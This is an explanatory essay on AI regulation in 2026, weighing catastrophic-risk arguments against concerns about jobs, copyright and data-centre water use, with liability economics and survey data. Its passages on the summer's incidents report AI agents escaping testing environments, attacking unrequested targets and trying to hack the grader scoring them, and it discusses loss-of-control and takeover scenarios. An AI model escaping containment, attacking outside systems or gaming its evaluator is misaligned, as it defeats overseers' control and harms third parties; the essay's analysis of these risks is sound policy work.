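# Does the Case for Regulating AI Rest on Safety, or on Jobs, Copyright and Water Use?

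## Four concerns about AI and what each asks the law to do

AI regulation means the laws, passed or proposed, that govern how companies build artificial intelligence, how people use it, and where its data centres can be built. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills have little in common, because their supporters want different things. Some fear a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of developers make. Others object that AI takes jobs, that developers train it on copyrighted work without permission, or that data centres use too much water and electricity. People who hold one of these views often regard the others as mistaken or as a way of changing the subject.

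### September 2026

The dispute escalated on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years doing research there and at OpenAI, its chief rival. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

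Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him the same week. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Some later coverage wrongly credits the 10 percent figure to Coxon.

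Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements of the same kind since 2023. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The setting had changed by the time Coxon posted. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models under test had broken out of their testing environments and into real computer systems, and a majority of Americans had opposed new data centres since the spring.

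Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models and set out steps for companies and governments. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*). President Trump dismissed the warnings.

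Other critics made the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or regulation away from harms already happening. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote on 10 September that AI already does harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. Four days later the science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the dangers that need urgent legislation are fraud, child sexual abuse images, violations of artists' copyright and political deepfakes. Richard Seymour was harsher, arguing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine that could end the world is also a machine worth enormous investment.

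They did not agree on which harms those are. Ball's list is mostly crime and deception. Plagiarism, energy and jobs appear together more plainly in Bray's *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026), a software developer's essay from November that was not a reply to Coxon.

### Who is harmed, when, and by what

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage too large to repair or compensate. One route is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. The other is loss of control, where the system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Existential risk is the kind of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Coxon and Hubinger had this kind in mind. A person can believe in one route and doubt the other. In *Why I'm not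 worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) thinks an AI strong enough to wipe out humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity, but sees a much higher risk of people using AI to kill one another.

The safety argument is that catastrophic risk is what justifies legal limits on developing frontier AI. A catastrophe would harm the public at large, including people who had never used the system. Harm on that scale has not yet happened, but the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a government summary of an expert review, lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, a smaller harm of the same kind, among those already occurring. Amodei forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Danger can begin before release, since the summer's escapes happened while the companies were still testing. (The computer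 scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, reads the OpenAI episode as ordinary bad security, because the company had switched off the usual safeguards and left the model a route to the internet.) A typical legal demand, already law under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, is that large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties.

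The other three concerns go here by the shorthand "everyday concerns", which implies nothing about their importance.

Workers lose jobs to AI at the deployment stage, when employers hand their tasks to an AI system. Some of this has already begun, and much of the fear is about the next several years. Hollywood's writers went on strike over the threat, and Curl and Rozenshtein point to coding agents that now write software with minimal supervision. Bray adds a labour complaint about training, which relies on badly paid people, mostly in poor countries, to do the grim work of correcting models' output. The usual demand is help for those who lose out. segyges, in *Some rough notes on AI policy*, a personal blog, argues that one country's ban on automating a job would only make its products uncompetitive, and that the remedy is retraining, a wider safety net or both. There are also narrower rules,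 such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which extends artists' publicity rights to AI-generated imitations of their voices.

The safety debate partly covers jobs. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" alongside loss of control and misuse. The same expert review classifies labour-market effects as systemic risks, separate from malicious use and malfunction, according to the IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

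The copyright concern comes from writers, illustrators, musicians and others whose work developers copied to train their models. They say the copying wronged them and continues to hurt them when the finished models compete for their customers, and they want to be paid. One proposal, extended collective licensing, would let developers train legally on copyrighted works and compensate rights holders without the impossible job of clearing billions of claims one by one. Bray prefers a royalty each time a model draws on somebody's work to answer a question, modelled on ASCAP and BMI, the American bodies that collect fees from radio stations and concerts and distribute them to artists. This would require models to produce a believable list of their sources, which Bray concedes may be technically impossible. The training licence would be a cost of developing a model, while the royalty would be a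 cost of using it.

Complaints about water and electricity come first from people who live near data centres and share their supply, and more widely from households that fear higher bills and people worried about the climate. The harm starts with the data centre itself, and is the same for its neighbours whether the machines are training a model or answering questions. *The problems with data centers*, a post by flatts on another personal blog, reports that US data centres use under half a percent of the country's fresh water, but that Google's cooling took close to 40 percent of the supply in one Oregon town, The Dalles. People who raise this concern typically want construction halted or limited. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict it.

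### Development, use and infrastructure

A rule on development binds the company that trains a model, whatever its customers later do with it. The law might require tests before release, outside audits or reports of dangerous incidents. Applications built on a flawed model can inherit the flaw, so the great advantage of regulating development is that one repair by the developer protects everybody downstream. Curl and Rozenshtein also list three drawbacks: nobody has a settled definition of "safe enough", developers may learn to pass the required tests without making their models safer, and the largest firms can most easily bear the cost of testing.

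A rule on use applies to whoever uses a model for a particular purpose. Illinois bans AI therapy chatbots, and several cities forbid their police to use facial recognition. Regulators can observe and measure the harms from a particular use where they occur, often through agencies that already oversee medicine, lending or hiring. But such a rule does not cover a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it.

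The third possible target is infrastructure, meaning the buildings and their chips, cooling and power lines. A construction limit applies whatever the machines inside are computing. Rules on infrastructure can also address concerns other than water or electricity. President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since repealed, sought reports on large computing clusters and identity checks on cloud providers' customers in order to oversee advanced AI.

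Laws also differ in when they apply. Advance regulation requires companies to meet rules before harm occurs, such as testing or licensing. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a response, while liability lets lawmakers learn from what actually goes wrong. Liability also needs a defendant who can pay. A licence fee paid five years late can still compensate an illustrator, but no payment can compensate people killed by an engineered epidemic.

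### Conflation and coalition

Conflation means treating evidence, remedies or rebuttals that belong to one concern as if they belonged to another. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the press described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, although the first deals with discrimination by automated decision systems and the second with catastrophic risk from frontier models. A legislator who accepts that label may conclude that a single "AI bill" can address every concern.

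People easily make the same mistake in ordinary argument. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay sets out a familiar case against AI: the models are unreliable, the data centres drain communities of water, and the technology is built on theft. Someone who corrects the water figure has answered only one of the three objections, but may think he has answered them all. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that the term "AI" has no coherent referent, and that protesting against it as a single thing ends up reinforcing the industry's hype and power.

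Groups in a coalition back the same measure for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio and his co-authors warned in 2023 that advanced AI could pose existential risks. Ng told the US Senate that year that such fears were "sensationalist". Yet each, for his own reasons, asked for laws that would make developers disclose more about their systems.

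A person can also hold several worries at once without conflating them. In *My Week* (2026), written a few days before Coxon resigned, the broadcaster Natasha Devon listed mass unemployment, surveillance, voice cloning and data centres as separate objections. Others claim that the concerns share a cause. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* says the cause is the power that private companies hold over the human future, whether or not extinction is likely. Evidence could count for or against that claim.

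### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument in September ran together three questions that can have different answers.

It is hard to say which concern is the most serious, because that means comparing well-measured harms of limited size with an enormous one whose probability is close to guesswork. A town can meter the water a data centre takes, but there is no similar way to measure Hubinger's 10 percent, which Ball thought was "plucked out of thin air". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, told the BBC that the figure was not unreasonable, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

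A concern's seriousness is not enough to justify rules on AI development. Job loss might turn out to be the largest harm of the coming decade, and the right response could still be income support, with no limits on training. The copyright dispute might be much smaller, but the copying takes place during training, so a remedy could directly affect how developers build their models. Supporters of the safety argument have to show that a rule on developers would lower the risk, not only that the risk is large.

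Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views do not make him more credible than Leike. A serious danger also may not make a good slogan. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats catastrophic risk as important but calls extinction the wrong frame for building public pressure. The same post credits the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction risk to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures, so legislators and voters may respond to different arguments.

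## The case that catastrophic risk justifies regulating frontier AI

The safety argument rests on five claims:

1. Frontier AI carries a real chance of catastrophe.
2. Nobody could reverse such a catastrophe or compensate its victims.
3. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore deters developers too little.
4. Only advance regulation of development reaches the danger, because a model can do harm before its maker releases it.
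5. Job losses, copying and water use each lack at least one of these features, so they do not justify the same rules.

Someone can want strict rules for frontier developers and think catastrophe is only one of the good reasons for them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people behaves as its developers intend. He says extinction would be so bad that it needs special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is tiny. But he also thinks threats to democracy and human rights get much less attention than they deserve.

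Bengio calls the danger an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people other than those who profit. He compares it to fossil fuels and to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. One common legal remedy is to make the company pay for the harm, so those who argue for regulation on safety grounds need to explain why that would fail here.

### When lawsuits fail to deter

Much of that reasoning comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, which compared liability for accidents with safety rules set in advance. Firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or may never be sued because victims cannot trace the harm to it. Both problems favour safety rules. The last factor Shavell considered was the cost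 of administering each system.

He had put much of this into algebra a year earlier. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a firm spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The public wants the firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

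x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the firm owns. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the two, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, a worse accident does not increase what it pays, so it takes less care than the public would want. Shavell thought this was common, even among large firms.

Suppose a developer has $400 billion in assets, and its next model has a 1-in-200 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected liability is at most $2 billion. Suppose also that a $10 billion safety programme would halve the chance of disaster.

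| | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it | Saving | Cost of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| The developer | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The programme is worth far more to the public than it costs, but it would leave the developer $9 billion worse off. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit, the developer's saving would fall to $500 million.

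The harm is 25 times the developer's assets, so the expected harm is 25 times the expected liability whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 200 or any other figure. This makes the claim about liability the most secure part of the safety argument, because people who disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree that no company could pay for one.

The example assumes that managers care only about money. Real managers would themselves live through the catastrophe or die in it, which gives them a reason to be cautious even without the threat of legal liability. Bengio replies that the future risks are so uncertain that developers easily convince themselves they will find a solution.

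A government could also narrow the gap by making developers buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums would turn a distant, ruinous loss into a regular bill that rises with the risk. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a firm that could never pay a claim has no reason to insure against one. The paper cites evidence from environmental law that such mandates can improve outcomes. But frontier AI has not produced the frequent disasters that would make the risk easy for insurers to estimate, and no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

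*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require official approval for frontier models, gives another reason to doubt liability: AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for developers to take full account of them. Scholars have not settled the point, and Gabriel Weil, whom the proposal cites, argues that tort law, which lets victims sue for harm, should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see each firm's circumstances and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability alone therefore works best when firms can pay in full and always face a lawsuit. Regulation alone works best when the threat of having to pay is very weak, and a mixture is best in between. An AI developer falls into more than one of these cases, because it could easily pay for a chatbot's libel but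 never for a pandemic. That is a reason to keep lawsuits for ordinary harms and add safety rules for catastrophic ones. But the model also assumes that the regulator knows how much each level of care reduces the chance of an accident, and nobody knows that about frontier AI.

### What jobs, copyright and water lack

Liability is well suited to copyright disputes. The victims can identify themselves, developers can afford to compensate them, and Anthropic has already agreed to pay authors to settle one such case.

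Liability does little for workers who lose their jobs to AI, because an employer who lawfully replaces staff with software generally owes them nothing for that decision. But income support can replace lost wages even after the job losses have begun, and it does not require rules on how AI models are trained.

Water use poses the biggest problem for the safety argument. Shavell thought that significant environmental hazards were a good reason for advance regulation, partly because the harm may be so widely spread, or so hard to trace, that nobody sues. By that reasoning, a data centre should meet conditions before it opens. The safety argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Water use may justify advance rules on where and how companies build data centres, but not on which models they train there.

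Supporters of this case can also take everyday concerns seriously, as Amodei does when he lists economic disruption among the serious risks. Alongside his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a separate policy framework for job displacement. According to Anthropic's summary, which has the same title, states would remain free to regulate child safety and consumer protection, which fall outside the proposed federal safety law. Amodei worries about all of these issues but asks for different laws to address them.

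### What AI researchers believe

The claim that the danger is real has the least secure evidence, much of it opinion. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran what they believed was the largest survey of AI researchers to that date. In autumn 2023 they contacted people who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The survey had three versions of a question about extinction, and each participant saw at most one.

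| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Participants also rated extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI by any route, even though loss of control is one of those routes. This suggests that the wording influenced their answers.

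About 68 percent of respondents thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5 percent or more. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, seeking power was the only one that the typical respondent thought less likely than not, and an important argument that AI could cause extinction depends on that trait. Many respondents also worried about more immediate harms. 86 percent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 73 percent said so of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 percent of worsening inequality.

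Grace and colleagues themselves supply much of the evidence that critics can use against their survey. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, but researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The participants know AI but have no special skill in forecasting. As a group, they gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to automating every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

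Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among audience members who answered an adapted version of the question before a talk at a public event at Harvard, but they had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Individual experts range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that set out to explain these extremes, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Sceptics may therefore be rejecting a case they do not know well, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about it.

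The 5 percent figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, and the answers are now three years old. They are better evidence that serious concern was already common among people who knew the technology. But those people disagreed about what to do. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower one, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. A larger share, 70 percent, wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

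### The incidents of 2026 and the evidence on misuse

The summer's incidents are a different kind of evidence, because they concern what AI systems did. In September Amodei said that the agents in the OpenAI incident attacked outside targets, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. The OpenAI agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears a swarm that behaves just as badly and is much more capable.

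The incident is good evidence for the bad behaviour but is little help in predicting when the capability will arrive. Melanie Mitchell blames OpenAI's poor security. That may well explain how the agents got out, but it does not explain why they then attacked anything. If poor security was the problem, a rule requiring better security would have helped.

The internet takeover that Amodei forecasts could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which the developer in the invented example might barely be able to pay. Liability fails completely only for the larger disasters that Amodei expects to become possible later.

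Among misuse risks, the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier AI could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He thought biological risks "may soon follow", but this is a forecast by the head of a company that sells the technology. Cyberattacks tend to be recoverable in a way that epidemics are not, so biological risk fits the claim about irreversible harm better, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

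In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar case in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. A comment published with it refers to CyberGym and ExploitGym, two evaluations in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. The employees can see things that outsiders cannot, but they gave no probability for this risk. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

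### Acting on a guess

Sebastian Benthall favours regulating AI but finds the talk of extinction irrational. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of the hazard, the exposure (the value of what is in danger) and the vulnerability of those exposed. The exposure could be every human life, but he argues that the hazard and the vulnerability are missing, because "AI" is too vague to be a hazard and people who predict extinction seldom establish how it would come about.

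With an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus itself, and AI researchers have not answered the scientific question of whether anyone could build one that kills everybody. Benthall says that if it is possible, somebody may eventually do it without AI. Public health institutions and penalties for making such viruses would protect people whether or not AI was involved, and some opponents of new AI rules would rely on this kind of resilience instead of limits on AI development.

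He is right that AI rules are not the only way to reduce the risk of an epidemic, so "only" in the fourth claim is too strong for misuse. But delaying the ability to build a supervirus by several years would still help a lot, and the hazard grows if AI lets many more people try. Rules on viruses or nuclear weapons are less useful against loss of control, because there the AI system itself is the hazard. Benthall asks how such a system could dominate humanity when people could sabotage its supplies of energy and components, and proponents of the safety argument have no tested answer.

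Bengio says that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This is a good argument for doing something, but a legislator cannot use it to decide how much to do. In the invented example, the $10 billion programme is worth its cost to the public only if the original chance of disaster is above 1 in 500. At 1 in 10,000, the public would spend $10 billion to save half a billion. Almost any estimate above zero justifies making developers report incidents, which costs little, but only a more substantial risk justifies stopping a training run. If the harm is extinction instead of $10 trillion, nearly any probability seems to justify nearly any expense, and the calculation no longer helps choose between policies.

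### Amodei's five principles

Amodei once thought it was too early for binding rules because, as he recalls in his June essay, the form of the risks was so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By June, he thought the risks had arrived. He wanted regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block a frontier model as it would an unsafe aircraft.

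Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quote most of the details:

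1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. They publicly disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but must follow a defined administrative process.
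3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. They judge whether its safety practices are adequate and verify that they operate as described.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with no human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
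5. The law controls the pace of progress across the industry, by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Several of these respond to problems in Shavell's analysis. Evaluators inside the company would reduce the regulator's ignorance, and assessments at the start of training would come early enough to catch a model that is dangerous before release. Amodei would also keep liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should still pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is usually more worried about AI than Amodei, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

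Amodei does not think voluntary restraint can replace a law, because a single company that refuses to take part could put the public at risk. Anthropic has nevertheless adopted some restraints on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January.

### Would the rules lower the risk?

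Amodei's September essay compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervision works because serious government penalties back it. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The five principles, which appeared later, in November, partly answer the first objection, since they would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government stop a training run.

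Officials would then have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science. He still supports the blocking power because he trusts companies even less than officials to weigh the public's interest against their own.

His group has also estimated how much time some of the measures would gain. Using its forecasting model, the group predicts that making every improved model wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It expects Anthropic's postponement of its next training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because the company's other research continues. These are medians of very wide ranges,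 but all are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The fifth principle might add more time, depending on where the law sets its thresholds. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

A delay also helps only if people use it to make AI safer and competitors elsewhere do not catch up. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei would protect that lead with tighter export controls on chips and better security at the companies, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and he wants to pause AI research now and negotiate a slowdown with China. If he is right about the time needed, most of the danger would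 remain even if the United States enacted all five principles.

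## The argument that mixing the concerns distorts the debate

People who want strict limits on frontier AI need allies, and most of those available oppose the industry for other reasons. Jeff Kaufman, who left his job to work on one of the catastrophic risks, described this awkward position in *Conflicted on AI Politics* in mid-2025. He often sees people resist AI with arguments he finds unconvincing. He thinks they greatly overstate its energy and water use, and that they compare its typical judgement with human judgement at its best. He expects people to spend more time making art, and thinks automating tasks usually frees workers to do something else. Yet if the only choice were whether to speed AI up or slow it down, he and these critics would choose the same option.

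Kaufman accepts that successful political movements include people with very different values. But he thinks reflexive opposition to building things has done great harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he doesn't want to encourage more of it. He shares some everyday objections to AI, including those about employment, scams and cheating at school. For now he still speaks up when an argument seems wrong, but he tries not to be too adversarial.

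The case for speaking up against mixing the concerns is that doing so could cause damage in five ways. The word "safety" could lose its meaning, people could reject a good argument along with a bad one, and advocates could look insincere. The public could also support remedies that do nothing about catastrophe, or a movement could drift from its founders' goals. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

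### Conflationary alliances

A "conflationary alliance" is a group that unites around a term its members understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the phrase in July 2023. His *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes about thirty conversations, mostly with academics, in which he asked what people meant by consciousness. Their answers included introspection, pleasure and pain, a sense of purpose, and being awake. More than 80 percent of the time, people seemed surprised to hear the other answers.

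They could all agree that conscious beings deserve protection because each of them understood "conscious" differently. A word with more meanings can support a larger alliance, but its members have a reason to resist a clear definition, because it would split them into factions.

Critch worked from memory with few notes, and one reader voted against the post because of its method but thought the idea valuable. He suggested that "safety" and "alignment" might work the same way but did not argue the point. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series on the subject, he says he had found no scholarly work on how such groups behave. He likens them to big-tent politics and to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same principles. Critch tries not to build an alliance this way himself unless he is willing to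 say openly that its members mean different things, since the group becomes an ordinary coalition once everybody knows that.

Much of the opposition to AI does not fit Critch's description, because its members know that they disagree. In February 2026 the safety group PauseAI organised a London protest with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, left complaining of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Some people on the labour left were just as unhappy to hear Senator Bernie Sanders talk about existential risk.

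A protest in San Francisco the next month is a better example. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, campaigns for each AI company to agree to pause if all the others do. Understanding AI notes that he didn't specify what a pause would involve, a technical and contentious question, and that this helped bring more people together. About 200 came, compared with about 25 at earlier American safety protests. Most of them seemed to fear an AI takeover, so a vague word like "pause" can hide disagreements even among people who share a main concern.

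### What "safety" means

Governments and researchers have broadened the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They show that people also apply the word to biased hiring software, the erosion of democracy and the moods of chatbot users. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit even included disruption to labour markets. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported that the US government's new AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

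People disagree about who is changing the meaning of "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of extinction from AI, told Albergotti that researchers on AI bias were probably broadening the word to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety had always covered many issues and that others were trying to narrow it.

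David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who himself fears extinction, largely blames his own side for mixing the concerns. In *Alignment and Safety, Part One* he says people with this fear adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as one of the newer meanings of safety. Under the engineers' definition, a data centre that polluted a river would be a safety problem in close to the old sense, while humanity's loss of control over its future would be a later addition. People who fear extinction therefore have a weak claim to exclusive use of the word.

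Stretching the term "AI safety" has done some political damage. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied it to "wokeness", and that this led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security". Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", a remark that Andrew Ng welcomed in *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*. But an administration that wanted to promote AI might have rejected the term even if its meaning had stayed narrow, and Krueger thinks the confusion has not harmed the discussion too badly.

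Some philosophers prefer the broad meaning of "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that this meaning helps people see what work on catastrophic risk has in common with work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Legislators can avoid much of the confusion by defining the harms they mean. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt mainly with mass casualties and major financial damage, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* explains. For everyday use, Critch has promoted the term "AI x-safety", where the x stands for "existential".

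### Weak claims and strong ones

Andy Masley fears a catastrophe from advanced AI but is best known for correcting claims about its water use. One figure he corrected, from a bestselling book, was a thousand times too high, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a post from summer 2026, he worries that serious people will group catastrophic risk with the false water figures and assume that both come from a general dislike of AI.

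Few listeners can check a claim about superintelligence, so they may sensibly judge a speaker by the claims they can check, even though a false figure about water has no bearing on whether AI could help somebody build a biological weapon. If they do, safety advocates would lose the most credibility by repeating bad statistics themselves. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that does this.

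Masley also thinks false water figures can weaken the safety argument before anyone refutes them. Someone who believes that every chatbot prompt is a shocking waste will find it hard to believe that the same prompt does something powerful. He has met people who avoided chatbots for environmental reasons and so never saw how fast the models were improving. This is plausible, but he is generalising from people he has met.

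Better evidence comes from the dispute over bias. In 2024 Google's Gemini model produced images of America's founding fathers as Black, and Albergotti reported fears that such incidents would hurt the wider AI safety movement. Krueger says something like that happened later, when the administration used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment and human extinction. This is one side's account, and he says he is unsure how well the tactic worked. Kaufman and Masley show that people can reject the water argument without rejecting the others, although both already knew the case for catastrophic risk well.

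### Changing the message

An advocate who fears extinction but campaigns about electricity bills gives people reason to ask what he really wants. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* openly recommends leading with more immediate harms, partly because of message tests. Ng has accused campaigners of switching from one fear to another.

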